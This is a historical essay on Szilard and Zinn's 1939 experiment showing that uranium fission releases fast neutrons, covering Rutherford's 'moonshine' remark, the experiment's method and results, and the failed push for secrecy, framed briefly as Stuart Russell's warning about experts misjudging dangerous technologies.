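# Szilard's neutron experiment of March 1939 and its use as a warning about AI

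## From Rutherford's "moonshine" to the discovery of fission, 1933 to February 1939

On 3 March 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn, at Columbia University in New York, saw that uranium gives off fast neutrons when its nuclei split. This made a nuclear chain reaction look possible, and with it nuclear power and the atomic bomb. Less than six years earlier Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses the two events to warn that experts can misjudge how near a dangerous technology is.

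Szilard, who came from Budapest, went to Berlin in 1919 to study engineering and switched to physics there. He had many ideas but little patience for developing them. According to a New York Review of Books review of William Lanouette's biography, he patented a particle accelerator in 1928 and never tried to build it. He left Germany at the end of March 1933, two months after Hitler took office, and in London he helped start a council that found posts for scholars whom German universities had dismissed. In September he had no post himself, and he had never worked in nuclear physics.

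### Neutrons, fission and the multiplication factor

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus with light electrons around it. The nucleus contains protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the element, so every uranium atom has 92 and every barium atom has 56. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 238 protons and neutrons in total, and most of the rest is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

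Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium, into two parts of roughly similar weight, with a large release of energy. One fission of uranium yields about 200 million electron volts, while the most energetic chemical reactions yield only a few (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). A neutron can start fission by entering the nucleus. As the nucleus splits, it may release more neutrons, which physicists call secondary neutrons. If these split other nuclei, and the neutrons from those split still more, the result is a chain reaction.

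Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. With k at 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then 810, and after about 66 rounds only one is left. At exactly 1 the reaction continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it grows. If each fission causes two more, a single fission is followed by rounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the nth round contains 2ⁿ. A kilogram of uranium-235 holds about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so about 81 doublings would reach the whole kilogram, though a real lump would blow itself apart first. The last ten rounds would account for 99.9 per cent of the fissions.

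Secondary neutrons alone do not guarantee a k above 1. Uranium gives off about 2.5 of them per fission on average, but some escape through the surface, and impurities absorb others. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Fission releases fast (high-energy) neutrons, but slow (thermal) neutrons, which have lost their energy in repeated collisions, split uranium-235 much more readily. A moderator, a material such as water or graphite, slows the neutrons. Nobody knew any of this about uranium in 1933. James Chadwick had identified the neutron only the year before, at Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge.

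### The moonshine remark

Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933 in Leicester, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, also at the Cavendish, had split lithium nuclei with accelerated protons, and newspapers had promised boundless energy and an end to manual labour. Badash and colleagues think Rutherford probably made the remark out of irritation at this sort of talk.

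Reports of Rutherford's speech differ in their wording. *The Times* of London, as reproduced in the physics blog post Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he called the bombardment of atoms a "very poor and inefficient" way of producing energy and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". Five days after the speech, *Nature* reported a warning that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". Today in Science History credits *The Times* with a popular third wording, which calls the energy "a very poor kind of thing", but that phrase is missing from the text on Backreaction.

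The version in the *New York Times* matters most for judging Rutherford. There he limited his claim to what physicists could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", and as a statement about 1933 it was correct. This qualifier is not a complete defence, though. In Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors also quote a passage from A. S. Eve's 1939 biography in which Rutherford wrongly doubts that anyone will "ever" control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent.

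Rutherford nevertheless had good reasons for his view. A proton is charged, so as it passes through matter it knocks electrons off atoms and loses energy each time. It nearly always stops before it hits a nucleus. According to Badash and colleagues' account of a lecture Rutherford gave in 1936, splitting one lithium nucleus releases some 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million causes a split. Even if each proton has an energy of only 20,000 electron volts, the experimenter puts in more than a hundred thousand times the energy that is released. The Associated Press collected reactions from American scientists in 1933, and Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley was more hopeful and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

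Rutherford's private beliefs are harder to establish. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011, in a passage that Backreaction quotes, that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock the energy and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. Some of the evidence supports Jenkin's view. In 1916 Rutherford told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would find out how to release the energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defence.

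Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that Rutherford was deliberately misleading the public. In a private letter of 1922, he assured an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that atomic disintegration would have happened long ago on a planet this old if it were feasible, and that he slept soundly. In the 1936 lecture, which *Nature* printed, he remarked that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. He is unlikely to have drawn attention to the one promising route if he had wanted to conceal it. Badash and colleagues think he rejected power from accelerators but was more guarded about neutrons, and this seems closer to the truth.

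### Szilard's answer, and its date

Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and wondered whether Rutherford was right. In *Creative Intelligence and Society*, Szilard (1946) explained to a lecture audience that neutrons do not knock electrons off atoms as they pass, because they have no charge. They need not stop until they hit a nucleus, whose positive charge does not push them away. So if some element captured one neutron and gave off two, each reaction would supply the projectiles for the next. Rutherford's calculations applied to a process in which the experimenter had to supply every projectile, whereas a chain reaction needs only the first few.

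By his own account, Szilard had the idea while waiting for a traffic light on Southampton Row in London. Richard Rhodes, in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), dates the moment to the morning of 12 September 1933, the day after the speech, and most retellings use that date. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the passage on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, notes that the timing is disputed.

In the 1946 lecture, Szilard said he had the idea in October 1933, "a week or two" after the meeting. These dates do not quite agree, since two weeks after the speech was still September. In his later taped recollections, he gave no date for the idea, saying only that he read the speech around the time of the meeting and that it set him pondering as he walked the streets. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, prefers October, partly because a heavy cold had kept Szilard from attending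 Rutherford's speech, but she calls this surmise.

October is better supported, because it is the only month that Szilard himself attached to the idea. The 12 September date assumes that he read the newspaper and solved the problem on the same morning. The choice of date doesn't affect the physics, but October would mean that Rutherford was refuted some weeks later rather than overnight.

### The search for an element

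Szilard now had a mechanism for a chain reaction but knew of no material that would sustain one. He had a clear idea of what a chain reaction might lead to, because in 1932 he had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, which describes a world war fought with atomic bombs. On 12 March 1934 he began to file British patent applications. He assigned the one on the chain reaction to the Admiralty, because in Britain only the government could keep a patent secret, and it was not published until 1949.

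Wellerstein went through the patent line by line and found neither a bomb nor much of a reactor. In its first example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron (a particle for which Szilard had no good evidence) and emits a single neutron, which a beryllium nucleus then absorbs, emitting a double neutron. Each step passes on only one particle, so k could never exceed 1. In another version, beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two. The neutrons would multiply, but by modern figures each reaction uses up 1.67 million electron volts instead of yielding energy. The March 1934 application also named uranium and thorium as examples of suitably unstable elements, though Szilard did not know that either could break in half.

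In the comments under the post, a reader called Gene argued at length that the error was not Szilard's, because the masses physicists accepted in 1934 implied that the beryllium reaction should release energy. Szilard also did write that above a critical thickness of material he could "produce an explosion". Gene is right about beryllium, and Szilard likewise recalled that the published mass of helium was wrong, as Hans Bethe later discovered. But Wellerstein's main point still holds, because a physicist in 1934 had no particular reason to think that a suitable element existed and could fairly have ignored the scheme.

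Patrick Blackett, then a professor in London, told Szilard that he might get money for such fantastic ideas in Russia but not in England. In the summer of 1934 Szilard borrowed the radium at St Bartholomew's Hospital. He and T. A. Chalmers, a young physicist there, showed that its gamma rays drive slow neutrons out of beryllium. This gave Szilard a neutron source that proved useful in 1939. He then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 for this but could not.

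By 1935 Szilard had listed uranium among the elements he thought might sustain a chain reaction, but he never tested it. Enrico Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and split it without knowing, mistaking the products for new elements heavier than uranium. Leading chemists in Berlin spent years fitting those products into an increasingly elaborate scheme of supposed elements.

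As Szilard learned more nuclear physics, he came to doubt his idea. He described the years from 1935 to 1938 as a time of becoming an expert, "a man who knows what cannot be done". Niels Bohr was also pessimistic, remarking in 1936 that practical use of nuclear energy seemed more remote with every advance in knowledge. Szilard's last candidate was indium, whose odd radioactivity he had hoped to explain by neutrons splitting the nucleus. Two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, ruled this out. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work.

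### Fission, and a chance of ten per cent

That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Herbert Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* dates the discovery to 22 December, one day after Szilard's letter. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what had happened. A uranium nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and an extra neutron can stretch it until the electrical repulsion between its two ends splits it. Frisch confirmed the result with a physical test on 13 January 1939, and Bohr carried the news to the United States.

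Szilard, who was living in New York by then, heard about fission from his friend Eugene Wigner in Princeton and immediately expected the fragments to give off neutrons. Heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than medium ones. Uranium-238 has 146 neutrons to 92 protons, a ratio of about 1.6, while the most common form of barium has 82 to 56, or just under 1.5. When a uranium nucleus splits, the two fragments therefore have too many neutrons at first. This was a good argument, but as Anderson, then a graduate student at Columbia, points out, nothing known at the time guaranteed that the surplus would come out as free neutrons.

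On 25 January Szilard wrote about the discovery to Lewis Strauss, a New York investment banker with whom he had been trying to finance an accelerator. He reported that the physicists at Princeton were like a stirred-up ant heap, but he thought they were interested only in the basic science, while he was interested in the energy. According to a summary by Badash and colleagues, he doubted that nuclear power would pay, but thought it might be possible to produce radioactive elements on a large scale and, unfortunately, atomic bombs. He wrote this more than five weeks before he first measured neutrons from uranium. On 26 January he telegraphed the Admiralty to disregard his December letter.

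Others were also quick to see the possibility. John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia, wrote in his notebook on 26 January that secondary neutrons, if they existed, could allow a self-perpetuating reaction. The same day, Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia, raised the possibility of neutron emission at a conference in Washington. Unlike them, Szilard wanted to keep the matter from the Germans. He was ill with a fever for a week or more, and after recovering he asked Rabi to tell Fermi that it should stay secret, but Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!"

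Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi, who had sided with Rutherford in 1933, replied that ten per cent was not remote if "we may die of it". He said a patient with pneumonia would get excited if his doctor gave him those odds of dying. The story comes only from Szilard, who recorded it on tape some twenty years later, so the wording is probably smoother than the conversation was.

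If Szilard remembered correctly, nobody in the room disputed Fermi's estimate, but they disagreed about how to act on it. Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while he thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. By 2 February Szilard was writing to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to urge secrecy, and he and Fermi were preparing to look for the neutrons.

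## The experiment of 3 March 1939

The experiment tested whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Splitting uranium takes neutrons, so a detector beside it would pick up neutrons whether or not fission released any. Neutrons from fission would also be scarce, because only a small fraction of the neutrons from a source cause a fission. Szilard's solution, which he explained in 1963 in written answers filed with his outline *America 1938 through November 1940*, was to split the uranium with slow neutrons and look for fast ones. Slow neutrons do not become fast ones as they pass through matter, so any fast neutron that came out would have to be new.

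### A source of slow neutrons

The usual laboratory source, a mixture of beryllium with radium or radon, was unsuitable for this. In that source, alpha particles strike the beryllium and knock out neutrons with energies of several million electron volts, which would make neutrons from fission hard to pick out. Szilard instead used gamma rays to free neutrons from beryllium, an effect he and Chalmers had found in London in 1934. Freeing a neutron from beryllium takes about 1.67 million electron volts, and few of radium's gamma rays carry much more than 2 million, so little energy is left for the neutron. In *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard*, Szilard credited the low energy of these "photoneutrons" with making the 1939 experiment possible.

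Walter Zinn, an instructor at City College who did his research at Columbia, had the rest of the equipment. According to Anderson, Zinn was already studying how fast neutrons scatter, and had begun to look for neutrons from fission using a source that fires nuclei of heavy hydrogen at one another. Szilard told him that photoneutrons would work much better. Zinn agreed, but said he had no photoneutron source.

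Szilard telegraphed Oxford for a block of beryllium he had left there, then tried to raise money for the radium. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he said his wealthy friends asked how sure he was that the experiment would work. He borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend, an inventor who lived partly on royalties, and rented a gram of radium. The friend asked to remain anonymous, but the typescript of the tapes identifies him as Benjamin Liebowitz. A note filed with the typescript dates Liebowitz's cheque to 9 March, six days after the experiment, so Szilard may have had the radium before he had the money. Columbia let him work there as a guest for three months from 1 March. Once he and Zinn had the radium and beryllium, the experiment took one afternoon.

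### What the cadmium shield did

*Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939), a two-page letter to the *Physical Review*, describes the apparatus. The radium sat in a beryllium block, and paraffin wax slowed the neutrons that came out. Paraffin contains a lot of hydrogen. A hydrogen nucleus weighs almost the same as a neutron, so a neutron loses on average half its energy each time it hits one. After fifteen or twenty collisions it is a thermal neutron, moving about as fast as the atoms around it.

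These neutrons then reached a cylindrical box holding 2,300 grams of uranium oxide. The detector was an ionization chamber, a vessel of gas with a voltage across it. Szilard and Zinn filled it with helium. When a fast neutron hits a helium nucleus, the nucleus recoils and strips electrons from the atoms in its path, and the freed charge makes a pulse of current. An amplifier enlarged the pulses, an oscilloscope displayed them, and a counter recorded them. A neutron can pass at most 64 per cent of its energy to a helium nucleus, so one with a million electron volts can cause a recoil of up to 640,000 electron volts. A thermal neutron has only a small fraction of one electron volt, too little to cause a pulse that the amplifier can pick up. Gamma rays from the radium also ionized the gas, so Szilard and Zinn had to ignore all pulses below a certain size.

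Szilard and Zinn surrounded the box with a removable sheet of cadmium half a millimetre thick. Cadmium absorbs thermal neutrons very strongly and lets most faster ones through, and Szilard had used it as a filter at Oxford in 1935. With the sheet in place, hardly any thermal neutrons reached the uranium. Removing it let them in but left the gamma rays and faster neutrons from the source much as they were, so any change in the count had to come from what thermal neutrons did in the box. A second piece of cadmium covered the chamber to keep thermal neutrons out of the helium.

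With the shield in place they counted 5 pulses a minute, and without it about 50. Chance makes a count of 50 vary by about 7 (its square root), so even one minute of each would have shown the difference clearly. They attributed the extra 45 pulses to fast neutrons from the uranium, and thought it "reasonable to assume" that these came from fission. The assumption was safe, because a thermal neutron has far too little energy to knock another neutron out of a nucleus without splitting it, as a fast neutron sometimes does.

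As a control, Szilard and Zinn replaced the uranium with lead, which is also heavy but does not split, and repeated the tests with the shield and the cap. They published no counts for the lead, but their draft of 13 March, also titled *Instantaneous emission of fast neutrons in the interaction of slow neutrons* (1939), contains some early counts. With uranium oxide around the source they saw about 70 recoils a minute, 40 to 50 more than with lead. When they counted only the most energetic recoils, they got about 80 in ten minutes with uranium and 4 without it. The ratio of counts with uranium to counts without it rose as they raised the energy threshold, as one would expect if the uranium was giving off neutrons with more energy than those from the source.

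So the neutrons were there, a few weeks after Fermi had put the chance at ten per cent.

### From 45 pulses to "about two"

To work out how many neutrons each fission releases, Szilard and Zinn needed to know how many fissions took place in the box. They couldn't count these directly, because the fragments of a split nucleus stop inside the oxide. So they replaced the helium chamber with one lined with a thick layer of uranium oxide, 25 square centimetres in area. When a nucleus near the surface of such a layer splits, a fragment can fly out into the gas and cause a very large pulse. This chamber registered about 45 fissions a minute. (That it also gave 45 is a coincidence.)

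Fragments can get through only about 0.005 grams of uranium oxide per square centimetre, so fissions deeper in the layer go unrecorded. The part of the layer where fissions could be recorded weighed 25 × 0.005 grams, or about 0.13 grams. The box held some 17,700 times as much oxide. If the neutrons reached all of it equally well, the box should have had about 800,000 fissions a minute (17,700 × 45).

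The helium chamber had recorded only 45 neutrons a minute from all these fissions, since most neutrons missed it or passed through the gas without hitting anything. If *n* is the number of neutrons per fission and *c* is the chance that the chamber records any one of them, then

45 = 800,000 × *n* × *c*.

Szilard and Zinn calculated *c* from the share of directions that led from the box into the chamber, the chamber's size, the pressure of the gas and the cross-section of helium, the effective target area each nucleus presents to a neutron. They found *n* to be "about two". They did not publish *c*, but their result implies that the chamber caught about one neutron in 36,000.

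Any error in *c* produces an error in *n*. If helium nuclei were half as easy to hit as Szilard and Zinn assumed, each fission would have to release four neutrons to produce the same count. They called their number "only a rough estimate", mainly because the cross-section of helium changes a good deal with the neutron's energy at around one million electron volts, and they did not know the energies of the new neutrons well enough to correct for this. They thought they had established only the order of magnitude, one neutron per fission. They were already repeating the measurement with hydrogen in the chamber, and published the result later in 1939. Szilard seems to have mixed up the two experiments in his list of publications, where he describes the first as having used hydrogen.

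### Were the neutrons late?

Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution in Washington had just reported that uranium kept emitting neutrons for some seconds after the bombardment stopped. The emission fell off with a period of about 12 seconds. Fermi had suggested that some fragments might go through one or more radioactive decays before giving off a neutron, which would explain the delay. Szilard and Zinn wanted to know whether their own neutrons were delayed in this way.

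To check for delayed neutrons, they irradiated the uranium, pulled the radium out of the beryllium, and watched the screen for 15 seconds. With the radium gone there were no gamma rays to hide the smaller pulses, so this test was more sensitive than the main experiment. They did this 50 times, for more than 12 minutes in total, and saw two pulses that "may or may not" have come from delayed neutrons. At the rate they had measured with the radium in place, they would have seen more than 500 in that time. They concluded that nearly all the neutrons they could detect came out in less than a second, though they expected on theoretical grounds that the true delay was far shorter.

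This did not contradict the Washington result. Delayed neutrons make up only about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235, so Szilard and Zinn could have expected three or four pulses from them at most. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes delayed neutrons as a side effect of the fragments' radioactivity, too few to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Badash and colleagues note, however, that they are vital for controlling a reactor.

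### The same answer from New York and Paris

On another floor of the same building, Anderson, Fermi and Hanstein, a graduate student, were looking for the neutrons by a different method, which *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (Anderson, Fermi and Szilard, 1939) describes. The experimenters put a neutron source in the middle of a large tank of water, which slows down both the neutrons from the source and any new ones. They measure the density of thermal neutrons, ρ, at various distances *r* from the centre, first with uranium in the water and then without. A thin shell of water at distance *r* has a volume proportional to *r*², so the total number of thermal neutrons in the tank is proportional to ∫*r*²ρ d*r*. If this total is higher with the uranium present, the uranium gives off more neutrons than it absorbs.

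Fermi's group began with a radon–beryllium source. Szilard went to Fermi and objected that neutrons from such a source have enough energy to knock extra neutrons out of uranium without splitting it, so the surplus might not come from fission. He offered to lend his own source. Anderson says that Fermi did not take the problem very seriously but repeated the experiment with the borrowed source and still found a surplus. Szilard, however, recalled that Fermi's experiment "did not at first work so well" until he had the new source. Whichever account is right, the published result did not depend on neutrons from the radon–beryllium source.

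In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski did what Anderson calls "essentially the same experiment" as Fermi's group. Their note appeared in *Nature* on 18 March, four weeks before the two Columbia letters appeared side by side in the *Physical Review* on 15 April. Anderson remembered the gap as a week or two. The Columbia physicists had sent their letters on 16 March and then asked the journal to hold them, because they were arguing over whether to publish at all.

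The two methods complement each other. Szilard and Zinn identified the new neutrons by their energy and found a tenfold difference between the two counts, which is hard to attribute to error, but their experiment did not measure how many neutrons uranium absorbs. The tank method measures the balance between emission and absorption, which is closer to what a chain reaction needs, but the difference is small. The French group reported a gain of about five per cent, and Anderson and colleagues warned that neutrons spreading slightly unevenly through the water could produce a misleading result of that size.

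The groups agreed less well on the number of neutrons per fission. The estimate at Columbia was about two. In April the French group reported 3.5 ± 0.7, a figure that Szilard quoted in a later draft, *Balance of Emission and Absorption of Neutrons by Uranium*. The correct value is about 2.5. Szilard's draft suggests one reason for caution about such figures. Calculating the number of neutrons per fission requires knowing how readily slow neutrons split uranium, which nobody had measured well in 1939. Underestimating this would make the calculated number of fissions too low, and so the number of neutrons per fission too high.

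The best early figure that year for the number of neutrons per fission came from Japan. Hagiwara (1939), in *Liberation of Neutrons in the Nuclear Explosion of Uranium*, described an experiment in Kyoto that also used a removable cadmium shield. He put 2.5 kilograms of uranium oxide beside a block of paraffin with a neutron source inside, and found up to 3.8 per cent more neutrons when thermal neutrons could reach the oxide. From this he calculated 2.6 neutrons per fission. The figure's accuracy was partly luck, because he had to assume that his detector was equally sensitive to neutrons of very different energies. He also estimated that the oxide absorbed 7 per cent of the source's thermal neutrons, more than it released, and concluded that thermal neutrons alone would not sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium oxide. The Columbia group had found that summer that uranium gave off more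 neutrons than it absorbed, so physicists who roughly agreed on the number per fission could still disagree about whether uranium produced a net gain.

### The chain reaction in the draft

Szilard and Zinn did not mention a chain reaction in their published letter. They came closest near the beginning, where they remarked that the number of neutrons given off by the fragments per fission might be "even larger than one". A nuclear physicist would have seen that this could make a chain reaction possible, but other readers could easily have taken the letter for a technical note about fragments.

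In the draft, dated three days before the letter, Szilard and Zinn discussed a chain reaction at both the beginning and the end. They warned that more than one neutron per fission might not be enough to sustain one, because uranium might also capture neutrons without splitting. Bohr had suggested in February that slow neutrons split only the rare uranium-235. If he was right, and the captures were due to uranium-238, then uranium with a higher share of uranium-235 would waste fewer neutrons. Weart writes that nobody had yet seriously considered isolating a substantial quantity of uranium-235. The draft shows that Szilard and Zinn had thought of the principle of enrichment by the middle of March, although they had no method for doing it.

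They left no explanation for the cut. Szilard had been pressing for secrecy since January, so caution is the most likely reason, though they may also have thought the passage too speculative for a short letter. According to Szilard, the French group did indicate in their *Nature* note that the neutrons might lead to a chain reaction.

The warning in the draft was correct. With two neutrons per fission, half of them must cause another fission to keep the multiplication factor, k, at 1. With the true figure of 2.5 the share falls to 40 per cent, and with the French figure of 3.5 it falls to 29 per cent. The gap between the two estimates therefore mattered a great deal, and Weart says that Columbia's figure made a chain reaction look "only barely possible". Anderson wrote later that none of the experiments had been "really conclusive". That is too harsh if he meant the existence of the neutrons,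 which three groups had now detected by two methods, but it is fair if he meant the chain reaction.

Szilard came to think that the important number to measure was how many neutrons uranium gives off for each thermal neutron it absorbs, whether or not the nucleus splits, rather than how many it gives off per fission. (In his 1963 answers he confused the two and wrote that the March experiment had shown about two neutrons for each one absorbed, which would have been a much stronger result.) By the summer of 1939, he, Anderson and Fermi put the number per neutron absorbed at perhaps 1.5. At 1.5, k drops below 1 if more than a third of the neutrons are lost before uranium can absorb them as thermal neutrons. Uranium-238 captures some while they are still slowing down, and the moderator, which a chain reaction with slow neutrons needs, absorbs others.

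## What the result changed, March 1939 to December 1942

### The attempt at secrecy

Szilard had been thinking about secrecy since 1935, when he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. Nobody took this up. In his letter to Joliot of 2 February 1939, he explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be particularly dangerous in the hands of "certain governments". He did not yet ask Joliot to do anything, but wrote that he might send a cable in a few weeks if the physicists in New York agreed to restrict publication, and that the letter was meant to help Joliot understand the cable.

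Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission but not that anyone wanted to keep it secret, and Weart thinks this made Szilard's letter look like a purely personal venture. No cable came, and Kowarski recalled that the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, so they "simply published".

The Columbia physicists finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops entered what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. On 19 March, Szilard and Fermi met in Washington with Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist. Szilard and Teller wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would accept the majority's wish. He agreed to have the journal delay the papers indefinitely.

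Before they left Washington, they learned of the French note in *Nature*. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not published the most important result, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

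Pegram took several weeks over it, and meanwhile Szilard's friends recruited supporters. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and close friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a proposal. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Blackett and Cockcroft promised their support in Britain, and Roberts's group in Washington agreed to withhold further papers. Bohr doubted that the plan could work but went along with it.

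The French refused. According to Weart, Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, was promoted only by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies passing between four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

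A mistake by an American news agency, Science Service, made matters worse. On 24 February it had reported the delayed neutrons found by Roberts's group, and on 16 March it described the French result as a confirmation of that report. The French concluded that the important news was already out, and cabled in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained that Roberts's neutrons were harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now". Since he refused again after this explanation, the mistake was probably not his main reason for refusing.

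Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. Weart says he did so because he did not know how many people Szilard's friends had won over. Szilard gives a more specific reason in *The Intellectual Migration*. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and took this as a sign that they had already spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

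On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Weart credits this paper with setting off government-backed research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In London the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. According to Badash and colleagues, by 26 April a British minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain Belgian uranium, and on 29 April a conference called by the German ministry decided to collect all the uranium in Germany.

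The French estimate was too high, and Columbia's would have worried people less.

Weart believes Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success", which seems generous. Few laboratories could do the experiment, but Hagiwara measured the number of neutrons in Kyoto that same year, and the Germans, who had discovered fission, could have done so as well. With Joliot's help the plan might have delayed the German and British programmes, but it seems unlikely that it could have prevented them.

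### Why a bomb seemed remote

Most of the physicists who opposed secrecy did not think that publishing would give anyone a weapon. On 16 April Bohr discussed with Wigner, Placzek and others at Princeton whether a bomb could be built. He said it could not, because nobody could separate enough uranium-235. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. Fermi also thought a bomb unlikely. Joliot's group expected nuclear power long before any weapon.

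They were right about the kind of bomb they had in mind, which was tons of natural uranium. To explode, uranium must go through its rounds of fission before the heat drives it apart. Fast neutrons make this possible in pure uranium-235, where a round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second and 80 doublings take less than a millionth of a second. In natural uranium, fast neutrons soon lose energy in collisions with uranium-238 and can then no longer split it, and the uranium-238 captures many of them. The multiplication factor, k, therefore stays below 1 however large the lump. A moderator can raise k above 1, but each round then takes thousands of times longer, so the material would heat up and expand long before much of it had split.

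Szilard did not know in 1939 whether fast neutrons could sustain a chain reaction. In his *Memorandum* (1939) of 23 April he proposed exposing uranium to thermal neutrons and measuring the ratio of radioactivity due to capture to radioactivity due to fission, then repeating the measurement with the faster neutrons from a radon–beryllium photoneutron source. If the ratio was much smaller with the faster neutrons, a chain reaction without a moderator was almost certainly possible. In August he still called the matter "an open question". He thought that if fast neutrons did work, it would be easy to build terrible bombs, though they would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane and have to go by boat.

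Badash and colleagues found that other physicists reacted in different ways. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. He saw the evidence a few hours later, and within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons. He was soon talking about bombs. In February he speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium combined with heavy hydrogen "might very well blow itself to hell". His colleagues at the California Institute of Technology treated fission as a purely scientific problem and did not pursue it. Frisch thought that a chain reaction was impossible because there were uranium deposits in the ground, an argument much like Rutherford's of 1922.

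This all happened in public. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in late April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory, and reporters wrote it up. His doubts were about separating the uranium-235, not about whether it would explode. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone at the meeting raising a moral objection. They attribute this partly to a sense that a weapon was distant and that the next generation would build it, if anyone did.

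### From water to graphite

Fermi, Szilard and Anderson spent the spring of 1939 investigating whether uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction. In a 540-litre tank of water, they surrounded a photoneutron source with 52 cans holding a total of about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide. They improved on the earlier tank method by dissolving manganese sulphate in the water, because manganese becomes radioactive when it absorbs thermal neutrons. They stirred the tank before measuring the radioactivity of a sample, so an uneven spread of neutrons could no longer distort the result. The radioactivity was about ten per cent higher with the uranium than with empty cans.

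They also found that the uranium absorbed about half of the source's neutrons as thermal neutrons. If the source gives off 100 neutrons, the uranium absorbs 50, which would leave 50 for the solution. But the solution actually absorbs 110, so the uranium must have supplied 60, or 1.2 for each neutron it absorbed. After allowing for the neutrons that uranium captures while they are still slowing down, they reached a final figure of perhaps 1.5.

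This was more than 1, but it left out the neutrons absorbed by hydrogen in the water. The tank contained 17 hydrogen atoms for every uranium atom, so hydrogen absorbed too many neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard recalled that the three of them still believed they had shown that uranium and water would work, until George Placzek, a physicist at Cornell, visited and corrected them. With less water, hydrogen would absorb fewer neutrons, but uranium would capture more of them before they slowed to thermal energies. They left the question open in their paper, submitted on 3 July. Placzek's doubts were justified, since natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water at any concentration.

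Placzek recommended helium as the moderator. Fermi found this so impractical that he joked about "Placzek's helium", but Szilard took the objection to water seriously and began to think about graphite, a form of carbon. A carbon nucleus is twelve times as heavy as a neutron, so a neutron loses little energy in each collision and needs more than a hundred collisions to become thermal. But carbon absorbs thermal neutrons about a hundred times less readily than hydrogen does. Szilard later gave another reason for abandoning water, that radiation would break it down into an explosive mixture of hydrogen and oxygen.

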